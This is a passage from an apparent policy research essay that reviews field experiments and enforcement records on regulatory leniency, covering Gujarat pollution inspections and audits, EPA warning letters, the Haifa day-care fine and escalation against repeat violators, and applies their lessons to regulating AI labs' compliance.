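At the end of the experiment, university engineering teams measured emissions at both groups of plants, on the understanding that the regulator would not use the results. In the comparison group, 61% of readings were within the limit. The extra inspections raised that share by 3.6 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 9% of the time. Average pollution did not fall detectably. The small improvement in compliance came from plants that moved from slightly above the limit to slightly below it.

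Part of the explanation may be that plants were only partly aware of the extra inspections. Nobody told them about the new schedule, and when surveyors asked how many visits they had received in 2010, they recalled only 0.71 more than the comparison plants did, well short of the true difference. The larger part is probably that the regulator kept its costly penalties mainly for plants that emitted at least five times the legal limit. With the extra visits, inspectors found about twice as many plants over the limit, but almost no more of these extreme polluters (35, against 33 in the comparison group). According to the economists' plain-language summary in Microeconomic Insights, *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, an average plant would have escaped a penalty even if inspectors had come every day.

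This may be evidence that ignoring small breaches wasted the inspections. In the expected-penalty model, doubling the probability of detection has no effect if the fine is zero. The regulator's files are consistent with this reading. Duflo and colleagues reconstructed 7,423 exchanges between the regulator and the plants. Each began with an inspection, and 87% ended there, with no warning or penalty. In the exchanges that continued, both punishment and compliance became more likely with each round. A plant that the regulator had just punished was 9.6 percentage points more likely to install pollution-control equipment, from a base of 4.2%. Punishment was not randomly assigned, so these figures may partly reflect which plants the regulator chose to pursue.

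The regulator may instead have been right to concentrate on the worst offenders. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the published version of the study, models how officials choose which plants to inspect. When the choice was theirs, officials visited half the plants less than once a year and might visit the dirtiest ten times. In the model, inspections targeted by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from a simulation, not a measured difference between two groups of plants, but it is plausible because a plant at six times the limit has far more pollution to cut than one just over it.

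The experiment can't show which reading is correct, because it added inspections and removed officials' choice of target at the same time, and it never varied the penalties. The two readings are also compatible. Gujarat's main sanction was to shut a plant down, typically for about 24 days. An agency with a penalty that severe has good reason to reserve it for the worst cases, and more visits to ordinary plants will then have little effect. The economists recommend penalties that are milder and more certain, such as a charge on each unit of pollution.

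Leniency toward small breaches was reasonable in Gujarat partly because inspectors could measure their size. A chimney reading shows whether a plant is emitting 1.1 times the limit or six times. An AI lab's late or incomplete test report provides no such measurement, so a regulator copying Gujarat's approach would first need another way to tell which labs were the extreme cases.

### Warnings with and without a threat

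Contractors in the United States who disturb old lead paint in homes must hold a certificate from the EPA. Few do, and the agency inspects fewer than 0.5% of renovators a year. For *Sending a Message*, Short, Toffel and colleagues (2026) worked with EPA staff to find out what kind of letter would persuade more contractors to get certified. They chose 25,000 Californian contractors who probably needed a certificate but didn't have a current one, and randomly divided them into five groups of 5,000.

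One group received no letter. Another received a basic letter that explained the rule, offered help and mentioned the possible penalties. The other three received the same letter with a short addition. The first added a threat, saying that EPA gives priority to inspecting uncertified firms and that many of those inspected pay penalties. The second added a business incentive, saying that Home Depot now hires only certified contractors for such work. The third added a moral appeal about the harm lead does to children and neighbours. The table shows the share of each group that obtained a certificate within four months.

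| Letter | All contractors | Never certified before | Certificate had lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Basic | 4.0% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Basic plus threat | 4.8% | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Basic plus business incentive | 2.5% | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| Basic plus moral appeal | 3.3% | 1.9% | 7.6% |

The threat produced the most certificates, 238 compared with 200 for the basic letter. Its advantage came entirely from contractors who had never held a certificate. Across all contractors, the difference was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p-value about 0.06). The friendlier additions did no better than the basic letter in either group, and the business incentive did worse in both.

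Advocates of cooperative enforcement would not have predicted this result. But the experiment compared different wordings of a warning, and EPA fined nobody in any of the groups. Every letter was a lenient response to a probable violation, and the biggest difference in the table is between getting a letter and getting none. The results therefore offer some help to a regulator deciding whether to ignore a minor violation or send a warning, but not to one deciding between a warning and a fine. All four letters also mentioned penalties, so no group received a purely friendly message. The researchers counted certificates, which contractors obtain by filling in an online form, and did not check whether anyone handled lead paint more safely.

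The results for lapsed contractors are relevant to Braithwaite's worry that threats destroy the goodwill of people who mean to comply. These contractors had complied once, and the threat did not discourage them from renewing. The moral appeal did, with 7.6% renewing after they received it, compared with 10.0% after the basic letter. Short and colleagues suspect that some of them resented the suggestion that an expired certificate made them a danger to children. A regulator might provoke the same reaction if it lectured a lab on catastrophic risk when writing about a late form.

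Letters don't always work. In Gujarat the regulator also sent randomly chosen plants a reminder of their permit limits, and Duflo and colleagues detected no effect on pollution or compliance. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Gujarat plants already knew the rules and dealt with the regulator regularly, whereas many Californian contractors may not have known about the certificate or may have assumed EPA had never heard of them. An AI lab with a legal department is more like the Gujarat plants, since it probably knows the rules already.

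The threat was also mostly a bluff, since the EPA had no money for more inspections. Short and colleagues think its effect could fade once contractors realise that an inspection is still unlikely. They also think large companies that can analyse their own risks may respond differently from the start.

### When the penalty is too small

Parents at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. The centres had no penalty for this. For *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late arrivals for four weeks in 1998. They then had six centres, chosen at random, announce a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents more than ten minutes late. This was roughly what a babysitter charged for 30 to 40 minutes. The six centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks. The table gives the average number of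 late arrivals per centre each week.

| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. One explanation, given in the study's title, is that the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues call this explanation "intuitively powerful" in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that the fine gave parents information. The contract didn't specify what would happen to parents who were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would eventually expel their child. Once the centre announced a fine of 10 shekels, parents had reason to believe that this was the worst that could happen. Lateness rose over several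 weeks, which suggests that parents were testing whether anything else would follow. They still had this information after the centre cancelled the fine, which would explain why lateness stayed high.

If the second explanation is right, the study supports leniency only where a firm still has reason to fear what would happen the next time. On that explanation, parents behaved better when the centres charged nothing because they thought something more serious might follow, and leniency can remove that fear too. If a regulator announces that a late filing will never bring more than a warning, labs learn, as the parents did, that the consequence is minor, and a warning is even milder than the parents' fine. The study therefore counts against any response that shows firms the penalty will stay small, whether it is a token fine or a guaranteed pardon.

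The study covered only six centres in one part of one city, and teachers always noticed the violation. The authors don't claim that every fine would have this effect, and they suppose that a very large one would have stopped parents coming late. A French city later introduced a fine for late parents at its municipal centres, and after a year the result was the opposite of the one in Haifa. This was not a randomised trial, but the French scheme differed in ways that fit the second explanation. The fine rose with the length of the delay and with the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort, so parents had no reason to think a small payment was the worst they faced.

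The Haifa result also limits when the advice from Gujarat, to make penalties milder and more certain, applies. A charge on each unit of pollution can be mild and still cost a firm more than cleaning up would. But a flat fine of $5,000 for a late safety evaluation would cost a large lab almost nothing compared with delaying a release, so the lab would probably treat it as a fee. The regulator would do better to waive the fine and leave open what it will do if the lab is late again.

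### Rewarding compliance and excusing mistakes

Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's model, in which closely watched firms comply to earn lighter inspection, with 114 students at Purdue University. Each student made 61 choices between complying and violating, and earned between $6.75 and $15.25 depending on the outcomes. The researchers varied the cost of compliance and the chance that a closely watched student who passed an inspection would be released. The table shows the results when compliance cost 200, where the model predicts that easier release will make the most difference.

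| | 90% chance of release | 10% chance of release |
|---|---|---|
| Violations under close watch, predicted | 0% | 100% |
| Violations under close watch, observed | 37% | 49% |
| All violations, predicted | 69% | 100% |
| All violations, observed | 70% | 58% |

Students under close watch complied more when release was likely, as they did at the other two main levels of compliance cost. But the difference was 12 percentage points, while the model predicted 100. A similar experiment by Clark, Friesen and Muller, which Cason and Gangadharan cite, had a comparable result, with 75% of choices under close watch compliant, compared with 63% here.

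Overall, though, students with easy release broke the rule more often than students whose release was unlikely, because they kept returning to the lightly watched group, where they violated about nine times in ten. Under close watch, even students with little hope of release complied about half the time. Those students spent longer under close watch, which works out at about 43 inspections per 100 choices, compared with 31 with easy release. In this experiment, the more forgiving rule reduced inspections and compliance by about the same proportion.

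Cason and Gangadharan explain the gap between model and behaviour by assuming that people usually choose the more profitable option but sometimes err, and err less when a mistake would lose them more money. This assumption fits the data well, but risk aversion does not. The cheapest version of Harrington's scheme makes compliance only slightly more attractive than violation for a closely watched firm, so people who choose this way would comply only about half the time. A regulator that offers lighter oversight as a reward for compliance should therefore make the reward large enough to be clearly worth having.

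The students in that experiment knew that inspectors never made mistakes. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied what people do when an apparent offence may be an accident. They had 384 people at a Harvard laboratory play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In each round, a player could give up 2 points to give the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. After every round there was a seven-in-eight chance of another. In the main sessions, the computer reversed one move in eight at random. Players saw what their partner had done but not whether the partner had meant it, much as a regulator can see that a report is late without knowing why.

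Most players forgave a first defection. When the benefit was 4 points or more, which is enough for cooperation to be sustainable, they cooperated 63–77% of the time right after their partner first defected, compared with 13–42% in comparable games without errors. Few played tit for tat, the strategy Scholz recommended to regulators. Common choices included "tit for two tats", in which a player punishes only after two defections in a row, and strategies in which a player stops cooperating for good after two or three bad rounds. No single strategy accounted for more than 30% of players in any version of the game.

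When the benefit of cooperation was 4 points or more, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies all left a first defection unpunished, and many also returned to cooperation after punishing. When the benefit was only 3 points, defecting every time was the most common strategy and earned the most. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one successful replication, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

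Waiting for a second offence helps because a partner who always means to cooperate will appear to defect in one round out of eight, but the chance of this happening in both of two given rounds is only one in 64. But a partner who deliberately defects every other round never triggers a punishment. A regulator that excused every isolated late filing could be exploited the same way, so it would need to count late filings over several years as well as consecutive ones.

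Players always knew what their partner had done and were unsure only of the partner's motives. A regulator may not see a lab's breach, so it has less room to be patient in this way.

### From students and contractors to AI labs

There are too few frontier AI developers to repeat the Gujarat trial on them. Even with 960 plants, the economists could barely distinguish a 3.6-point improvement from chance, and only about a dozen labs have safety frameworks. A regulator could still treat labs differently and observe the results, but it would have to rely on case histories rather than statistics.

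The people in these experiments also had much less at stake than a large AI lab would, and much less help in deciding. Purdue students risked a few dollars. Many of the Californian contractors were individuals or small businesses, probably without regular legal advice. A large lab can employ people to estimate the chance of an inspection and study how the regulator handled earlier cases. The students made fewer mistakes with practice, so an experienced company may behave more like the calculating firm in the models than they did. If so, it would take more advantage of predictable leniency and be less influenced by empty threats, but also respond more strongly to a credible offer of lighter oversight. This is a guess, since companies decide in groups and Cason and Gangadharan studied individuals.

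None of the five experiments involved concealment. Teachers saw every late parent, the EPA could look up who held a certificate, and independent engineers measured the emissions in Gujarat. The researchers did not test whether harsh treatment of small breaches leads people to hide them, or whether forgiveness leads people to admit them. The case for leniency towards AI labs depends mostly on these two effects.

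In the field experiments, behaviour depended on what people expected the authority to do next. Haifa parents came late more often once they thought they knew the worst that could happen to them, and Californian contractors applied for certificates when they thought an inspector might come. Expectations would probably spread much faster among AI labs. A factory owner in Gujarat could learn about the regulator mainly from visits to one plant, whereas if a regulator published a decision to forgive one lab's late evaluation, a dozen labs that watch each other closely would all learn what to expect for their own.

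## What inspection records and surveys of firms show

Enforcement records cover longer periods than the experiments do, and the firms in them faced real penalties. But agencies inspect and fine the firms they already suspect, so a simple comparison of harshly and gently treated firms mostly shows which firms were worse to begin with.

Fines can appear to increase violations even when they reduce them, if the regulator fines the worst plants. Suppose a regulator oversees 100 plants, of which twenty are badly run and commit ten violations each a year, while the other eighty commit one each. The regulator fines the twenty bad plants and sends the rest a friendly letter. The fined plants then cut their violations to seven each because of the fines. A researcher who looks only at the following year will find seven violations at each fined plant and one at each plant that got a letter, and may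 wrongly conclude that fines cause violations.

Comparing each plant before and after its fine can mislead in the opposite direction, making the fine look more effective than it was. If the regulator fines plants after an unusually bad month, many would have improved the next month anyway.

Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why do Plants Comply?*, studied records on 116 American pulp and paper mills from 1979 to 1990. Mills that had faced more enforcement in the past complied less with air-pollution rules. They attributed this to targeting, since regulators focus on mills that broke the rules, and a mill that broke them last year is usually still breaking them this year. So they predicted how much enforcement each mill would face from the year, the state and the state's political support for environmental regulation, none of which depended on the mill's behavior. Mills with more predicted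 enforcement complied more.

Researchers often can't tell from inspection files why an agency inspected a particular plant. Garner interviewed twelve inspectors in two states for *Why Do Corporations Obey Environmental Law?* (Simpson, Garner and Gibbs 2007), a study of water-pollution permits funded by the US justice department. Inspectors might visit a plant because it had a bad record, because a neighbour had complained or because it was close to another plant on their route, and they typically didn't write down the reason.

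### One mill's fine and its neighbours' conduct

*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) provides the best evidence that penalties work. It covers 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills in 23 US jurisdictions, which had to measure their own discharges and report them every month. The records show 423 violations of the limits on two common kinds of water pollution between 1988 and 1996. Regulators imposed 24 fines for these violations, about one for every 18, and issued 44 formal orders and notices that carried no fine. The fines ranged from $500 to $600,000 and averaged $48,000.

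To correct for targeting, Shimshack and Ward measured how each mill's conduct changed over time, so that a permanently bad mill couldn't distort the results. For inspections, they also used the rate of visits to other mills in the same state that month, which reflects how active the agency was rather than what it suspected about one mill. The table shows how much these corrections matter.

| What the regulator did in the previous year | Violations before correction | Violations after correction |
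|---|---|---|
| Fined any mill in the state | Fewer | Fewer |
| Fined this particular mill (extra effect) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Sent this mill a formal order or notice | More | No clear change |
| Inspected this mill | More | Fewer |

A fine on one mill cut the probability of a violation across the whole state by about 64% in the following year and 27% in the year after that. The first-year cut at the fined mill itself was only slightly larger, at 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Similarly, the inspectors Garner interviewed said that staff at one plant often heard about enforcement against others nearby, even in different industries.

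These regulators left most violations unfined, but a single fine still changed the behaviour of mills that weren't fined. So a regulator can probably forgive many violations if firms have recently seen it punish one. But the effect had more than halved by the second year, so a regulator can't rely on one fine for long.

The evidence on formal orders and notices supports leniency less. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that they improved compliance at the mill that received them or at any other. The letters to Californian renovators were more effective, but the mills are more like AI labs because they already knew the rules.

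Whether a fine was issued mattered much more than its size. A 1% larger fine reduced the probability of a violation by only about 0.11%. A mill that heard about a neighbour's fine could not be sure how large the next one would be, whereas the parents in Haifa knew exactly what they would pay for being late.

Only eight of the 23 authorities fined any mill for these violations, so the estimate depends on few events. The result concerns excess pollution, not late filing, because Shimshack and Ward left out penalties for paperwork and reporting errors.

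Mills may also have reacted to a neighbour's fine by falsifying their reports. Shimshack and Ward tested for this by comparing reports from months with and without an inspector on site, including months in the year after a fine, and found no significant difference. They concede that the test would miss a mill that quickly cut its discharges for the visit, which was possible because inspectors had to discuss their plans with managers beforehand. But employees who falsified a report risked prison, and an inspector could take a water sample to check it. It is harder to check whether an AI lab has really looked for a dangerous capability, so a fine on one lab might lead the others to report less without behaving any better.

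### Which plants respond to inspections

Gray and Shadbegian found that mills differed a lot in how they responded to enforcement. Mills that made their own pulp, a much dirtier process than turning pulp into paper, complied less often and responded less to inspections. The economists' model suggests a reason for both. If each step towards compliance costs a plant much more than the last, the plant will stop early, and extra pressure from inspectors will get it to do only a little more.

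An AI lab probably faces both kinds of cost, since filing a form on time is cheap and delaying a release to repeat a safety test is very expensive. More frequent inspections would therefore improve paperwork first. A regulator that saw late filings disappear could easily overestimate how much else had changed.

Plants owned by large companies responded less to inspections than other plants did, but more to other enforcement actions. Gray and Shadbegian had expected this, because a company that sells nationally has more to lose from bad publicity and a large plant is used to routine visits. The biggest AI developers resemble these companies more than they resemble a small independent mill. If they react the same way, a regulator would gain more from being willing to take other enforcement action than from inspecting often.

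Mills that broke water-pollution or workplace-safety rules were also more likely to break air-pollution rules. This correlation doesn't show that one kind of breach leads to another, since bad management could cause both. But it does suggest that a firm neglecting one duty is more likely than average to be neglecting others. A regulator can therefore waive the penalty for an AI lab's late report and still treat the lateness as a reason to check the lab's other work.

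### Escalating against repeat violators

US air-pollution enforcement is lenient towards most violators and much tougher on a minority. According to *A Sparse Grid Approach for the Nonparametric Estimation of High-Dimensional Random Coefficient* (2024), a plant with few and mild violations is a "regular violator", but regulators can label a plant with repeated or particularly severe violations a "high priority violator". Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated the effects of this escalation in *Escalation of Scrutiny*.

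They accounted for targeting by modelling both a regulator that responds to a plant's history and a plant that decides when to invest in cleaner equipment, knowing how the regulator will respond. From plants' actual behaviour, they estimated how costly investment, fines and the high-priority label were, and found that all three were costly to most plants. They then used the model to calculate what would happen if the regulator stopped escalating.

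Without escalation, damage from pollution would rise by 164% if fines stayed constant, and the regulator would have to raise fines by 519% to keep damage constant. Under escalation, a plant that commits a minor violation has a reason to clean up even if the fine is small, because another violation could move it into the high-priority group. Harrington's model of lightly and closely watched firms depends on the same incentive.

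This is good evidence for going easy on a first minor violation, provided that the regulator keeps count of violations and becomes much tougher if they continue. It does not support forgiving every minor violation regardless of history. A severe first violation also gets no special protection.

The model also includes gradual forgiveness. *A Sparse Grid Approach for the Nonparametric Estimation of High-Dimensional Random Coefficient* describes a version in which a plant's accumulated violations lose 10% of their weight every quarter, so one violation counts for about two-thirds of its original weight after a year and about an eighth after five years. A regulator would need a slower rate for a lab that files one or two reports a year, because otherwise each late report would lose most of its weight before there were enough to form a pattern.

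The figures come from a simulation rather than from an agency that actually gave up escalation. They also depend heavily on how well Blundell and colleagues inferred plants' compliance costs, which only the plants know. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### A study that found little deterrence

Simpson and colleagues found almost no effect of enforcement on the firms that experienced it. They combined records from 1995 to 2000 for 212 large pulp, paper, steel and oil facilities belonging to 73 companies. The facilities exceeded their discharge limits 4,608 times, or about 1.2% of the times they could have. Regulators' responses ranged from phone calls and warning letters, which the researchers classed as informal, to administrative orders and court cases. These responses were rare, and in a typical quarter a company received none.

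At first, both informal and formal responses seemed to lead companies to commit more violations. When the researchers controlled for a company's earlier violations, wealth and number of facilities, informal responses were no longer linked to later violations. Each formal response was still followed by about 0.28 more violations in the next quarter, but two quarters later there was no clear difference. Simpson and colleagues think companies needed more than three months to fix the problems.

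When Simpson and colleagues added court cases to the formal responses, small increases reappeared for some pollutants. They suspect that their corrections didn't fully remove the effect of targeting, since agencies take only the worst offenders to court. They doubt that punishment provoked defiance, as Braithwaite warned it can, because a defiant company would have had to remove or neglect its pollution controls on purpose and then report the results.

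The study's results are compatible with those of Shimshack and Ward, who used the same federal database for some of the same years, although the two appear to contradict each other. If a fine improves conduct at every mill in the state, a comparison between the punished company and its neighbours will show no difference, because both have improved. Shimshack and Ward found no clear extra effect on the fined mill. They also found no detectable effect from administrative orders, which Simpson and colleagues counted among the formal responses.

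The study's evidence against cooperation is weaker than its evidence against penalties, because agencies keep poor records of cooperation. Inspectors told Garner that they often gave technical advice or helped a plant fix a problem without issuing any notice, and their agencies were still working out how to count this help. Only part of what inspectors did was recorded in official files, and even less reached the federal database. A company with no recorded response may have received a lot of informal help, so comparing other companies with it is a poor way to judge whether such help works.

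### Comparing cooperative and coercive regulators

Earnhart and Glicksman (2015), in *Coercive vs. cooperative enforcement*, avoided that gap by surveying US chemical plants with water-pollution permits. They got usable answers from 215 of about 1,000 plants. They scored each plant's relationship with its regulator from 0 to 7, adding a point for each cooperative feature, such as treatment that the plant considered always fair, regular contact with the same official, or a willingness to let inspectors in unannounced.

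Plants with more cooperative relationships checked their own compliance more often. Each extra point of cooperation was associated with about 24% more self-audits a year, even after the researchers accounted for the plant's size, age, and recent inspections and penalties. The median plant did one self-audit a year. Self-auditing isn't the same as compliance, but Earnhart and Glicksman cite earlier research in which plants that audited themselves more often complied better with their discharge limits.

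The causation could run the other way, since a plant that often checks itself has fewer problems for an inspector to find and will probably get on better with the inspector. Earnhart and Glicksman ran statistical tests for this and found no sign of it, but such tests can easily miss it in a sample of 215. Some points on the scale also describe the plant more than the regulator. For example, a plant that always lets inspectors in unannounced probably has little to hide.

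The survey can't show what truly coercive enforcement does, because hardly any plants experienced it. About 97% called the relationship generally cooperative, and only 2% scored 3 or less. In effect, the researchers compared very cooperative relationships with fairly cooperative ones. A good relationship also didn't exempt plants from penalties. Regulators took enforcement action against these plants an average of about 0.18 times per plant per year. In an earlier paper from the same project, *Depiction of the Regulator-Regulated Entity Relationship in the Chemical Industry*, Glicksman and Earnhart (2007) found that most relationships mixed cooperative and coercive features.

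Earnhart and Glicksman summarise older studies that compare whole jurisdictions, most of which support coercion over cooperation. Harrison (1995) found that pulp and paper mills complied with water-pollution rules significantly less often in Canada, where regulators relied mainly on cooperation, than in the United States. Burby (1995) compared American states' efforts to stop soil washing off urban land and concluded that the best programmes tended to be highly coercive. Comparing jurisdictions avoids the problem of a single agency punishing its worst firms, but Canada and the United States differ in many ways besides enforcement.

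Burby and Paterson (1993) found that cooperation improved compliance with performance standards, which set a result and let the firm decide how to reach it, much more than compliance with specification standards, which prescribe the method. This makes sense because an inspector's advice is more useful to a firm that has a choice to make. By that reasoning, cooperation would help more with a duty to keep a model's risks below some level than with a duty to file a specific report by a fixed date, since a lab needs little advice on how to meet a deadline.

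The United States also moved towards leniency in the 1990s, which gives a rough comparison over time. *Deterrence vs. Cooperation and the Evolving Theory of Environmental Enforcement* (Rechtschaffen, 1998) describes how many states cut inspections and penalties in favour of persuasion. In 1996 Congress passed a law requiring federal agencies to have policies for forgiving small businesses' minor violations. The Coast Guard's waiver programme stems from this law.

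According to Andreen (2007), which Earnhart and Glicksman also review, compliance among large water polluters stayed about the same while many states made this change. In Simpson and colleagues' sample, recorded violations fell by 37% between 1995 and 2000, while the number of facilities fell by only 7%. These findings count against the fear that compliance would quickly collapse once regulators became more lenient. They don't show that leniency worked, because equipment was improving and states changed their policies at different times.

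### Better attitudes and better conduct

People who feel fairly treated by a regulator may come to think better of the rules without following them more closely. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, point out that researchers had rarely tested the overall theory of responsive regulation, even though its ideals came from a lot of fieldwork. They distinguish a "tit for tat" version from a "restorative justice" version, which puts more weight on discussing and repairing the harm. The tit for tat version is mainly a theory about incentives, so it could succeed even if firms resented the regulator, while the restorative justice version relies much more on changing what managers believe.

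In research on Australia's competition regulator, Parker and Nielsen measured businesses' attitudes and behaviour separately. Businesses that saw the regulator as a threat did somewhat more to manage their compliance. Seeing it as both strong and fair improved both compliance management and attitudes. They interpret this as support for responsive regulation, although only a minority of businesses thought the regulator was responsive.

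The behaviour studied was again management, such as setting up internal systems, and a company can have an impressive compliance department and still break the law. Firms' perceptions are also an uncertain guide to what the regulator did, since a business that has never been in trouble has little reason to think the regulator unfair.

Simpson and colleagues give a good reason for caution about surveys. They analysed violation records and also asked company managers what they would do in hypothetical situations. Legal sanctions substantially affected the managers' answers, as did their own ethical views and their company's internal compliance system. Yet in the records, sanctions had little visible effect on the companies that received them. The managers may have overestimated how they would react, or their decisions may take a long time to change what a company discharges. Either way, a lab's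 sincere promise to do better after a warning is only weak evidence that it will.

### The penalty behind the cooperation

Cooperation was associated with better management in the American chemical plants and among the Australian businesses, and regulators in both countries could also punish firms. State and federal agencies took enforcement action against the chemical plants during the survey years. Parker and Nielsen explain in *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems* that the Australian regulator encouraged companies to adopt compliance programmes and sometimes forced them to. The businesses with the best attitudes saw the regulator as both strong and fair.

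The inspectors whom Garner interviewed for Simpson and colleagues said they needed both informal advice and penalties. They valued advice and often relied on good relationships to get problems fixed, but they thought advice worked better because they could report a violation and the agency could penalise it. Garner interviewed only twelve inspectors, in front of their supervisors, and inspectors have an interest in believing that their powers matter. Still, they had no reason to exaggerate the importance of penalties over advice, since they saw giving advice as part of their job.

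Virginia shows how a cooperative policy can go wrong when the threat of enforcement disappears. In 1997 the state's secretary of natural resources told Congress that enforcement action means "failure". A year earlier, according to Rechtschaffen, state auditors had found that Virginia was not taking meaningful action even against persistent and serious violators. Rechtschaffen doesn't say how much pollution resulted, so the case shows that persuasion had replaced enforcement but doesn't show how firms responded. He recommends that agencies offer more advice and help but keep deterrence as the basis of the system, and he opposes policies that automatically rule out penalties.

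None of these studies compares cooperative regulators that had a credible penalty with similar ones that didn't, so they can't prove that the penalty made cooperation work. They do show that cooperation had the best results where firms had seen the regulator punish someone. A new AI regulator that forgave minor violations before it had ever fined a lab would be trying an approach that these records don't cover.

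## Whether tolerated violations stay just under the line or grow

Leniency towards minor violations can still weaken compliance even if the regulator keeps a credible penalty in reserve. Firms might keep committing violations just small enough to be tolerated, or small violations might lead to larger ones, so that a lab forgiven for a late report this year skips a test next year. The first outcome is easier to manage, because the regulator decides how much to tolerate and so knows roughly how bad the violations can get, whereas escalating violations can go past that limit.

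### How researchers measure bunching

If firms settle just inside a limit, their results should show bunching, an unusual concentration of cases just on the safe side of it. To measure bunching, researchers sort the cases into narrow ranges and estimate how many would fall in each if the limit didn't exist, usually by fitting a smooth curve to the ranges further from the limit. They then compare the curve with the actual counts.

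Suppose the limit for a pollutant is 100, and the curve predicts 60 plants between 95 and 100 and 50 plants between 100 and 105. If there are actually 95 plants in the first range and 15 in the second, there are 35 more plants than expected just below the limit and 35 fewer just above it. The most likely explanation is that about 35 readings are below the limit only because the limit is there.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the curve, which is a guess at what the readings would be without the limit. People also tend to round numbers, which can create a cluster at 100 unrelated to the law. A bigger difficulty is that the count doesn't distinguish plants that cut their emissions just enough to comply from plants whose readings were altered while their pollution stayed the same.

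### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Gujarat, the Indian state where economists tested extra inspections, also requires plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure its emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether changing this arrangement would make the reports more honest. Plants were paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the required samples.

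The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers chose half of the plants at random, randomly assigned auditors to them, and paid those auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges rechecked 20% of these auditors' readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on accuracy, with 52,500 rupees per audit for the most accurate half and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter. Towards the end of that year, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the ordinary system, where the auditors had no warning that anyone might check.

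The table shows the share of particulate readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Particulates are the dust and soot from boiler chimneys.

| | Auditors' reports | Engineers' checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the particulate limit, while the engineers found 59%. The cluster of readings just under the limit came mostly from false reporting, since the engineers would have found the same cluster if plants had been adjusting their emissions to land there. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors favoured numbers just under the limit because they would attract less attention than very clean readings. The auditors also missed some plants that were very clean, perhaps because inventing an unremarkable number was cheaper than measuring.

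The reforms cut false reports of compliance from about 29% of all readings to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed system. This suggests that the new incentives changed how auditors behaved, and didn't just attract more honest ones. Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, the experiment can't show which part mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, but the researchers didn't randomise the bonus separately.

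Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. The drop was clear only for water pollution, and it came mostly from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. This pattern fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, who had the most to fear from an honest report. A few extremely high readings in the comparison group account for part of the estimate. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

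A regulator that wants to forgive small breaches needs to know which breaches are small. Officials in Gujarat received reports that showed most plants narrowly complying, but some of those plants were far over the limit. An AI lab that chooses and pays its own outside evaluators gives them a similar reason to report a score just below the level that would require extra safeguards.

### Florida's speeding tickets

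In Florida, the fine for speeding rises by $75 once a driver is more than nine miles per hour over the limit. Nearly a third of all speeding tickets are for exactly nine, and fewer than 1% are for eight or ten. Goncalves and Mello (2025), in *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, attribute the cluster to police officers, who often write down a lower speed than they observed, which gives the driver a discount. Officers who patrol the same area on the same shifts see much the same traffic but differ widely in how often they do this, so drivers holding their speed just below the increase can't explain the cluster.

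The officers don't apply this leniency evenly. *A Few Bad Apples* (Goncalves and Mello, 2018) used the bunching to measure racial bias in the Florida Highway Patrol. Minority drivers were less likely than white drivers to get the discount, and 40% of the officers accounted for the whole gap. If a regulator's staff informally round violations down, they could likewise treat some labs better than others, and the regulator's records would not show it because they would contain only the rounded figures.

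Goncalves and Mello identified the source of the bunching by comparing officers, while the Gujarat researchers repeated the measurements. If many labs reported results just inside a limit, a regulator could check whether the cluster appeared only in the files of certain officials or evaluators, and have someone else repeat the tests, before concluding that the labs were exploiting its tolerance.

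### Lowering the tolerance on a Finnish road

The most direct test of whether people exploit a tolerance band is to shrink it and see whether their behaviour changes. *Effects of reduced threshold of automated speed enforcement on speed and safety* (Luoma, Rajamäki and Malmivuo, 2012) reports such a test with speed cameras on a two-lane rural road in Finland. In September 2007, the authorities lowered the threshold for enforcement from about 20 km/h over the limit to 4 km/h over, and publicised the change. The study compared speeds before and after the change with those on a control road where the threshold stayed the same.

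Average speed fell by 2.5 km/h, and the share of drivers over the limit fell by 11.8 percentage points. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2010) says this halved the share of speeders, which implies a fall from roughly 24% to 12%. Average speed over a 6.5 km stretch of road fell by more than 3 km/h, so drivers were not just braking at the camera. Speeds also became more uniform.

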